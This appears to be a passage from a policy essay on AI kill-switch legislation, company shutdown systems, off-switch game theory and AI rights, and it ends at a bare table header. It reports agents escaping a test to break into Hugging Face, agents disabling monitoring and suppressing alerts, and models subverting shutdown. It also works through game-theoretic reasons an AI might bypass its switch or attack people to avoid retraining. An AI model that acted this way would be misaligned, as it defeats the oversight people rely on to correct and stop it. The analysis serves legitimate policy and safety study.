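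The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not cover its sponsors' main example, the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

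Once an incident has occurred, the procedure would run as follows.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 days after the company learns of the incident | The company reports it to the Secretary |
| None | The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and may order a proportionate response |
| "As soon as practicable" | The company preserves weights and telemetry, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
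| None | Officials verify this by audit, telemetry or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress |
| 48 hours after the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| 5 days after that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it |

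Officials cannot act on an incident until they hear about it, and that first step is the slowest. The later steps favour the government. A company that received a mistaken order could wait a week for the Secretary's answer and would then have to go to court. If the company earned $500 million a year, that week would cost it nearly $10 million in revenue. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

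### From "full shutdown" to emergency orders in California

California considered a shutdown requirement two years before Congress did. SB 1047 would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. This definition was clearer than the federal bill because it expressly included training. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

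Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the part of his veto message quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he objected to a solution that was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened a group of experts, who supported whistleblower protections in their final report in June 2025 but did not mention a kill switch there.

SB 53, which Newsom signed that year, put the group's recommendations into law. It kept protection for whistleblowers but dropped the shutdown duty. It also required developers to report serious incidents, within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

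The legislature found that prompt reports allow the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). But SB 53 gave no official the power to stop a model, so even a timely report could leave the state with little to do except call the company.

Newsom changed his position because of the events of 2026. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances "undetected for months". In the order, he asked for recommendations by 16 November on a kill switch for frontier models, with independent organisations continually checking that the switch worked. The order did not require a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out.

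The recommendations that followed would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This goes further than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. That bill would have required developers to install a shutdown switch but largely let them decide when to use it.

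AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. Suspending training would stop a successor before it existed, suspending use would cover work inside the company, and suspending release would keep the weights and the service from the public. The federal bill is clear only about models already in commercial use.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that AB 1 would let the government shut models down "if the risks are too high". The government could use this power before any incident, which is an advantage when the possible harm is irreversible. But officials would have the harder job of judging a danger that had not yet appeared. The evaluators that AB 1 would place inside the companies could help, because the state would no longer depend only on what developers chose to report.

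Congress could weaken this arrangement without changing the emergency power. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced bar states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Emergency orders are not on that list, but California would need the audits and reports to know when to issue one. A later outline from one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal rules do. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a maximum.

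KTVU reports that the package California legislators introduced on 7 December would also ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. Such a plan is useful if it records decisions that people would otherwise argue about during the emergency. It should name the employees who may stop the model at any hour, list every place where the model runs, and explain how each essential service would switch to its backup.

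Only a drill can show whether a shutdown plan works. A developer could stop one cloud region at a time, which would inconvenience few customers but would not prove that it could stop every region at once. A full drill would prove that, but would briefly cut off every customer. California could not quickly start the independent checks that Newsom asked about, because his order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the organisations that would do them.

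### The stop button in EU law

The European Union has passed a stop requirement for high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include triaging emergency patients, deciding who gets credit and helping to run the electricity supply.

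These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The words "safe state" refer to the condition equipment should be in after the software controlling it stops, which the American bills largely leave to later rules. Software that controls a pump or a power line can do damage if it stops halfway through an operation, so the designer has to decide beforehand what that state should be.

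Under Article 14, however, a nurse could stop the hospital's own system but not the same underlying model running elsewhere. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That is closer to an emergency order, but it applies to the EU market and would not stop a developer's internal research in California.

### What companies have built

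OpenAI has gone beyond what American law requires. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system at the company that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A rule could set a time limit like this instead of "as soon as practicable", and an inspector could check it by timing a halt.

Fast agents can still do a lot of work in 35 seconds. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face break-in, each produce 50 tokens a second. Before the halt, they would produce 1,200 × 50 × 35 = 2.1 million tokens, or about four days of a researcher's work at the rate that Chan and colleagues use. If nobody noticed the problem for three days, the same agents would do about 31,000 days of a researcher's work. OpenAI took days to connect the break-in with its own test, so detecting the problem sooner would have helped far more than a faster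 off switch.

The 35-second figure is also for jobs that OpenAI's central system controls, so it is not evidence of how fast the company could stop copies that a partner or customer runs.

Microsoft has focused on how the model behaves. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. The ranking matters because an agent trained hard to finish its work could treat a stop command as an obstacle.

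Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, training may fail to instil the intended rule, as it did with the key-collecting AI that Salib describes. OpenAI's switch is a better basis for a legal duty because it is meant to work whatever the model has learned. The training Microsoft plans would be a sensible addition, since it could reduce how often anyone needed the switch.

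### A shutdown order in practice

Suppose a developer's model meets both federal tests and runs as 100,000 copies. The developer runs 60,000 itself, on servers it rents from cloud A. Cloud B runs 30,000 and sells access through its own platform, which earned it $600 million last year. Cloud C runs 8,000 for a group of banks, and earned $40 million from that work last year. People who downloaded the published weights run the last 2,000. A hospital uses cloud B's service to sort emergency patients.

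The developer discovers that copies of its AI doing ordinary work for customers have been hiding some of their actions from its monitoring software. This is an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, even though nobody has been harmed. The developer could wait two weeks to report it but does so the same day, and the Secretary orders a shutdown.

The developer stops its own 60,000 copies, within a minute if it has a system like OpenAI's. Cloud B is a separate company, so the Secretary may need to send it a second order. The Secretary can do this because cloud B offers the model to others and earns more than $500 million from it. Cloud C earns too little to be covered, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with cloud C, or on having kept a technical means of cutting off cloud C's copies. SB 1047's duty on cluster operators might have applied to cloud C more directly.

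If the Secretary orders an immediate stop, the hospital's emergency staff could lose a tool they rely on. The Secretary could instead let cloud B keep the hospital's copies running for 12 hours with fewer capabilities while staff move to a backup, but a model that hides its actions would then go on sorting patients. The Secretary would not have to choose between these dangers if the federal rules had required a tested backup.

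| Duty or power | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order to the developer | The 60,000 copies on cloud A | Copies that other companies run, unless the developer can cut them off |
| Federal order to cloud B | Another 30,000 copies | Cloud C, which earns too little from the model |
| Notice to users | The hospital, "to the extent practicable" | Any guarantee that the notice arrives before the model stops |
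| Backup, if federal rules require one | The hospital's patient sorting | Faults that the backup model shares, and staff who have never practised |
| Preservation of the weights | The evidence investigators need | The risk that someone steals the stored weights or restarts the model |
| Order under AB 1 | The model's use and release, and the training of a successor | Copies that people have already downloaded |
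| Stop function under Article 14, for an EU hospital from December 2027 | That hospital's own system | Every other copy, and the need for a backup |

The developer can take its files off the internet, but the 2,000 downloaded copies remain. The federal bill exempts people who offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and most small companies would fall below the revenue test. Some of the copies are probably abroad, and stopping those would take an international agreement.

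If cloud C cooperates, the orders stop 98 per cent of the copies. That would protect nearly every customer from a fault in a commercial service, but it may achieve very little against a model that can spread by itself, because the model, or anyone with one of the remaining copies, could make thousands more.

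## The case for and against keeping AI easy to shut down

Shutdown rules cost money, and officials will sometimes use them to stop a system that was doing no harm. The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a developer that can stop a faulty model can then look for the cause, retrain the model and start it again. Without that ability, the developer has to get everything right before switching the model on.

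The power to stop an AI system can be worth having even if people rarely use it. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance of an emergency in which a working off switch would prevent $50 billion of damage. The switch is then worth $100 million a year on average.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* that a superintelligent AI would have a reason to obey the law if it knew that people could destroy it. They also want the means of stopping it to be outside its software, because an AI that can rewrite its code could remove any safeguard written there.

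### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to examine when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the AI is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering a single action, and it can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

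Suppose an AI system is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching the system off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. If the system waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

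Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, waiting yields 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6, which is still much better than acting. But if the system is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 8.5 and waiting for the same person yields 8.45, so by its own estimate the system does slightly better if it avoids the switch.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
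|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | −2 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 8.5 | 8.45 |

With these payoffs and a 10 per cent human error rate, acting without waiting for the person becomes the better choice once the system is about 94.7 per cent sure. If the person errs only 1 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 99.5 per cent, so better human judgement gives even a confident system a reason to wait.

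Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI system never does worse by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, provided the person is perfectly rational. The proof depends on the system treating the person's decision as evidence about what the person wants. A system that treated the decision as random would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

Deferring to a person is not always right. For example, a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool should not let the toddler stop it. A law therefore has to settle both whether there is an off switch and who may use it.

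The 95 per cent case also shows why the law should require a switch that works however confident the system is. If the system's confidence is justified, making it wait lowers the expected value by only 0.05. If it is overconfident and the true chance is 60 per cent, letting it act yields −2, while making it wait yields 4.6, a difference of 6.6. Always making it wait is therefore worthwhile if the chance of that mistake is more than about 1 in 130.

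Developers can also make systems less certain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a case in which the person first communicates a preference to the system. It finds that when the person is not fully rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, uncertainty makes a system less useful, and that the loss is larger when the system has more actions to choose from.

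### When the system knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system may do better by avoiding the switch even when the person makes no mistakes.

In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely.

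| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best by approving the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run the older code without asking, which happens half the time, and to ask only about the newer code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

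The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, because the person can then make every decision at least as well as the assistant. Partial remedies are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which the assistant's best policy is to defer less often when the person is given more information.

In an emergency, an official will usually have much less information about a model's behaviour than its developer does, and perhaps less than the model itself. Detailed records can reduce this difference, but they are no substitute for a switch that the model cannot bypass.

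Both games also assume that the system wants what is best for the person, which no developer can yet guarantee. A system with some other goal would have more reason to resist, since it could not achieve that goal once switched off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which AI systems sometimes tried to subvert their own shutdown under certain conditions.

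### Misuse by governments and attackers

A government that can stop dangerous models can also stop models that its critics rely on. An official could declare a model unsafe a month before an election because opposition newspapers use it, or halt one company's model while letting a favoured rival keep running its own. Even if a court later overturned the order, the election would be over or the customers would have left.

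The history of emergency powers gives some support to this fear. English commoners had gained some basic legal protections by the 1400s, but Alexander and Simon recount that these did not cover supposed enemies of the state. From 1487 to 1641, the state could bring almost anyone it called an enemy before the Star Chamber, a court notorious for its lack of accountability. A vague definition of a dangerous model could create a similar exception to legal protections.

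One reply is that governments will act in an emergency whether or not they have a suitable law. The Commerce Department has already used an export law to halt two Anthropic models. A statute designed for such emergencies can require written evidence and the same test for every company, while an improvised order requires neither.

American constitutional law also has a general test for how much procedure the government owes someone before taking away their liberty or property. Alexander and Simon describe its three parts: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest. Applied to a shutdown order, the test would probably favour acting quickly in the first hours and holding a proper hearing soon afterwards, because the model does no further harm while it is off. An order that lapsed after seven days unless a judge renewed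 it would fit the test. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must instead go to court to have the order lifted.

Attackers could misuse a shutdown switch too. If one command can stop every copy of a widely used model, a hostile state or criminal gang that steals it could disrupt thousands of businesses or blackmail the developer. The federal bill reduces this danger by having officials issue orders that each company's staff carry out, so there is no national switch to steal. Companies can also use separate controls for each region and require two people to approve a shutdown.

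These precautions make a genuine shutdown slower. If each of two keyholders is available immediately 95 per cent of the time, both are available only about 90 per cent of the time. Appointing several deputies would help, but would also give an attacker more people to bribe or deceive.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy consider the possibility that an AI might bribe or kill the people who control its off switch. They suggest a dead man's switch, which shuts the AI down automatically if nobody is left to operate the switch or if someone tampers with it. This would suit a research model that nobody outside the laboratory needs, but it would make a public service easier to attack, because tampering with the switch would be enough to shut the service down.

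### People who depend on the system

The off-switch game gives a stopped system a value of 0, but a hospital or bank that loses a model it relies on can be much worse off than that. In the first example, if stopping the system causes its users a loss of 5, the value of waiting for a perfect judge falls from 6 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the loss is 20, as large as the loss from the harmful action itself, the value falls to −2, the same as acting without asking, so the switch has no benefit even though it still works.

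Opponents of shutdown powers can argue that an official who misjudges the danger could cause a disaster to prevent a smaller one. But this risk is an equally good argument for making shutdowns less harmful through backups and graduated responses. A shutdown does more harm as more services come to rely on a model without a backup, so a requirement to keep one is easiest to meet if it comes early. Even with backups, officials might not have time to move every hospital to a replacement if a model were attacking other computer networks.

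### Open models

A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would in effect forbid them from publishing the weights. SB 1047 avoided this by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

Restricting the publication of model weights would have drawbacks. Published weights let university researchers examine a model directly and let small companies adapt it without asking the developer's permission. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it when the developer's servers fail. Published weights also offer some protection against the abuse of shutdown powers, because a government cannot cut off every user of a model by ordering one company to shut it down.

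Supporters of a shutdown duty can answer that only the most dangerous models need such restrictions, and that a developer can still publish later if its caution proves unnecessary. This is a good reason to assess the most capable models before publication, but it does little to justify burdening the many smaller models whose worst misuse would do limited damage.

### Whether a switch breeds false confidence

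People who believe they can stop a system may take risks with it that they would otherwise avoid. A company might cite a shutdown switch it has never properly tested as a reason to release a model early, and a regulator might accept that reason. The problem in this case is too much trust in the switch, and realistic tests would help.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument that applies even to safety measures that work. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, which would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

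The argument has three premises. The first is that a serious AI failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse the result will be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If all three are true, safety measures make things worse.

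Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, a brief lapse could be catastrophic once AI was powerful enough.

Unlike the climber's chalk, a shutdown switch can limit the damage after a failure has begun. The paper also discusses handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and let the climber slow her fall, and it accepts that they could be a great idea. Suppose damage is proportional to an AI's power, and that having a switch delays the first serious failure until AI is three times as powerful. The switch then has to prevent more than two-thirds of the damage to leave people better off than they would be without it. A well-tested switch might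 do that for a hosted model, but probably not for one that had already spread to other people's machines.

Another weakness is the emphasis on the first failure. The paper describes a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. The paper's reply is that with AI, an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones. That is possible, but it is a speculative reason to let thousands of people die.

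For lawmakers, the most useful point in the argument is that people may take more risks once they have a safeguard. A law that let developers build riskier models because they had installed a shutdown switch could cancel its benefit.

### Whether the threat of destruction makes AI more dangerous

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect that the power to destroy AI would deter it from attacking people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect the same threat to provoke some AIs to attack. They consider AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that differ from people's, and are strong enough to have some chance of defeating people.

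Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. Suppose its goals overlap by 40 per cent with those of the company that owns it, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company would want to switch off or retrain the first AI, and the police and courts would support the company. Either step would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it would have a reason to disable people first.

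Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff, and only the ranking of each side's payoffs matters, not their size.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

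If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening the AI with further punishment would not deter it, because it already expects people to destroy it.

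Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be deleted would probably fail to prevent conflict between AI and people. In their example, such a right could make obedience worth 1,500 to the AI, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, while people still got 3,500 from using it. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. The AI might also doubt that people would respect a right that cost them money, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger later.

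They propose instead to give such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. Both sides gain from each trade, and they can keep trading only if neither destroys the other. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

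That calculation counts distant gains as equal to immediate ones, though they are usually worth less. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just require more trades, but in their example it could keep the total too small however many trades there were. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. Daily trades could meet that condition if the AI discounted the future by less than about 20 per cent a year, but yearly trades almost certainly could not.

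Trade also does not rule out war. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the rational choice, so the new game is a stag hunt in which each side needs assurance that the other will not attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights early could provide that assurance, because people would be giving up something valuable while they were still strong enough to refuse.

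The most serious objection is that an AI with property could buy more compute, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving itself without human oversight and possibly a requirement to keep records of how it used its compute. They would also deny it rights to privacy and to copy itself freely. But someone would have to be able to enforce these duties against an AI that was growing richer and more capable.

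People also need something to sell. An AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its machines if chips were its scarcest resource, because it could then use its chips for more valuable work. But if energy were the scarcest resource, people would compete with the AI for it, and the AI might do better by taking their share. The paper acknowledges that rights would not protect people from an AI powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses.

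Salib and Goldstein's argument is compatible with some shutdown laws. They write that people can reliably control weaker AIs, including those of early 2025, so these do not create the dilemma. A law that kept later systems easy to stop might prevent it. Salib and Goldstein also say that even an imperfect off switch would give an AI less to gain from conflict, and so encourage it to cooperate. Their proposal is most relevant if shutdown laws fail and people have to live with systems they can no longer reliably stop.

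### Moral status, and the difference between pausing and deleting

Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights on the grounds of human safety, and their argument does not require AIs to have feelings. A separate argument is that an AI might have moral status, meaning what happens to it matters for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or something else, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness or for that ability in a machine.

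Alexander and Simon examine what would follow if the law one day recognised some AIs as persons with a right to continued existence. They do not think present systems qualify. They suggest possible criteria, including reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness, and the ability to make and keep promises.

They argue that even such a right would permit an off-switch. If a developer stops an AI but saves its weights and current state, it can later resume where it left off. The pause restricts its liberty, as quarantine restricts a sick person's, but does not end its existence. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that AI safety may not really conflict with AI rights, because people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it.

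Courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive measure that achieves the purpose. If pausing an AI is enough to protect people, courts would find it hard to justify deleting it. Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted monitoring AI without legal personhood could suspend a dangerous AI at once. A board of people and AIs would then review the case, and a representative chosen beforehand by the suspended AI would speak for it. The board would have to keep reviewing the case, because a permanent pause amounts to deletion.

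They also suggest that a reliable promise of revival would give an AI less reason to resist being shut down. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would not believe a similar promise. People who had suspended a dangerous AI would have little to gain by restarting it, and the AI might realise this. Alexander and Simon think the promise might be credible if the AI had the stronger and more permanent rights of a natural person, which a state cannot withdraw at will.

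Storing a model is much easier than guaranteeing its revival. According to Alexander and Simon, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the models' possible welfare. The commitment covers the weights, but the right Alexander and Simon describe would also protect the state of a running system. For a model with thousands of copies running, that could mean saving thousands of different states.

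Preserving a model's weights is a reasonable precaution even for someone who doubts that models have moral status, because deletion cannot be undone. A developer can keep the weights and still shut the model down in an emergency, but it has to guard a retired model as carefully as a current one.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, opposes protecting models for their own sake. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that he believes AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, while Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026) reports that Suleyman has since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very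 hard to control.

His claim about consciousness goes further than the science can yet support. His claim about control is easier to test, since a developer could train two versions of a model, tell only one that its welfare matters, and compare how they respond to a shutdown command. If he is right, the danger comes from what models learn about themselves, not from storing old weights. A developer could keep the weights without training any model to value its own survival, although later models might still learn about the policy from their training data.

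## Finding and punishing violations

If a developer ignored an order to shut down its model, customers would notice that the model was still answering. Officials would find it much harder to catch a developer that secretly used AI to build better AI.

Suppose a law like California's SB 27 lets a developer use at most 40 per cent of its compute for frontier research, and makes it wait 75 days before using a new model for that research. A developer with 100,000 chips finishes a model on 1 June, and a week later the model is designing its successor on 10,000 of those chips. The developer labels this work safety testing, which the law allows during the wait. Its next monthly report lists 40,000 chips for research, 45,000 for serving customers and 15,000 for risk mitigation. The last figure includes the 10,000 chips used to design the successor, so 50,000 chips are actually doing research, and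 the developer has broken both the cap and the waiting period.

### Why research is harder to detect than a release

Anyone with an account could prove that a developer had released a forbidden model, but automated research is harder to detect because it happens inside the company, on the same chips and with the same software as permitted work. Testing whether a model could train other models is a sensible safety measure, but it leaves much the same records as trying to get the model to train them, and the difference lies in what the company does with the results.

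Secret research also has no victim who might report it. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face because Hugging Face told it. If the agents had spent those days improving OpenAI's next model instead, outsiders would have had nothing to notice.

### What each kind of evidence can show

According to Newsweek, SB 27 would have developers report each month how much compute they use for risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. An evaluator could compare the total with electricity bills and chip purchases, which might expose a hidden data centre. But in the example, the total is correct and only a label is false, so the evaluator has to look at individual jobs.

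Suppose all jobs are the same size, and the evaluator checks 30 at random but recognises a false label one time in 20. Falsely labelled jobs make up 10 per cent of the total, so each check has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing one. The chance that at least one of the 30 checks does so is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14 per cent. If the evaluator checks only jobs labelled as risk mitigation, two-thirds of which are falsely labelled, the chance rises to about 64 per cent. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on work labelled as exempt.

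SB 27's independent checks would begin 18 months after its cap took effect. No one could check that period afterward unless developers had kept detailed records from the first day.

Evaluators who work inside the company can ask questions that a report does not answer, such as why a safety test is sending its results to the training team. AB 1's state-assigned evaluators could do this. According to Stan, Ro Khanna's bill would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory and have them report directly to a new federal agency. Evaluators inside a company could still overlook a few false jobs among thousands, and they might hesitate to accuse people they see every day.

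An auditor hired by the company also has a conflict of interest, because its next contract depends on the company's goodwill. California passed a law in September that tries to reduce this conflict. The state says the law creates a framework for certifying independent organisations to review AI models and sets standards of independence and integrity for AI auditors.

Employees are often the best source of evidence about intent, since an engineer may know that a label is false. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report such things. But the legislature removed protection for contractors before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AB 1 would strengthen the protections.

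Automation also reduces the number of possible whistleblowers. If a hundred engineers do forbidden research, any of them might report it, but if AI agents do the work, perhaps five people know what it is for. Those five may own shares that would lose value if they spoke up. Legislators could offset that loss by paying informants part of any fine.

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rents, and chip sellers know how many they have delivered. Their records could reveal computing power that a developer left out of its reports, but not what the reported chips were doing, so they would not help in the example. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer with enough computing power to train a covered model intended to use the cluster to deploy one, according to LegiPlex. Khanna's agency would regulate the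 advanced chips that laboratories use.

Incident reports help only when something goes wrong and the company notices, and successful secret research might cause no incident. The legislature narrowed some of SB 53's reporting categories to events that cause harm, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met the threshold. AB 1 would cover such losses of control and require developers to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

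The public would see little of this evidence. SB 53 exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law, according to a bill summary on CalMatters. Companies may be more candid in confidential reports, but researchers and journalists cannot point out what those reports omit.

AI systems may also damage the evidence. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Developers should therefore store their logs where neither staff nor models can alter them.

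### From a tip to a court case

Suppose one of the five people tells the attorney general in August that the safety tests are really research. Officials demand the job records and find that the results were used to train the successor. The developer replies that it was testing the new model honestly and used what it learned, as any company would.

That defence might work, because SB 53 exempts false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Prosecutors would need internal messages about the real purpose of the "tests", or records showing that the training team requested them. Requiring developers to log which jobs contributed to each new model would make the case much easier to prove.

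California's suit against OpenAI gives some idea of how an investigation might go. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

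The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, a regulator relying on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

Bonta's suit uses two laws not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but, weeks before the break-in, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

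An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that common, that is also a reason for rules that cover every laboratory.

The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. The nuisance claim would require the court to accept that a company's experiments interfered with a public right, even though Hugging Face says the agents reached only five customer datasets.

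Even if California won on both claims, existing law would apply to self-improvement only indirectly. A developer that automated all its research, kept its agents contained and promised the public nothing would probably break neither law. The deception claim could encourage companies to promise less. But because unlawful practices are also covered, a company that broke a new AI law might also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

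### How large a penalty would have to be

A company that treats a breach purely as a business decision will obey the law if

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that officials detect and prove the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

Suppose the developer's head start is worth $5 billion, and officials have a 10 per cent chance of proving the breach. To deter the breach, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion / 0.1 = $50 billion. A $10 billion fine would have an expected cost of only $1 billion, so the developer would still expect to gain $4 billion.

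| Law or proposal | What it punishes | Penalty | What it would take to reach $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
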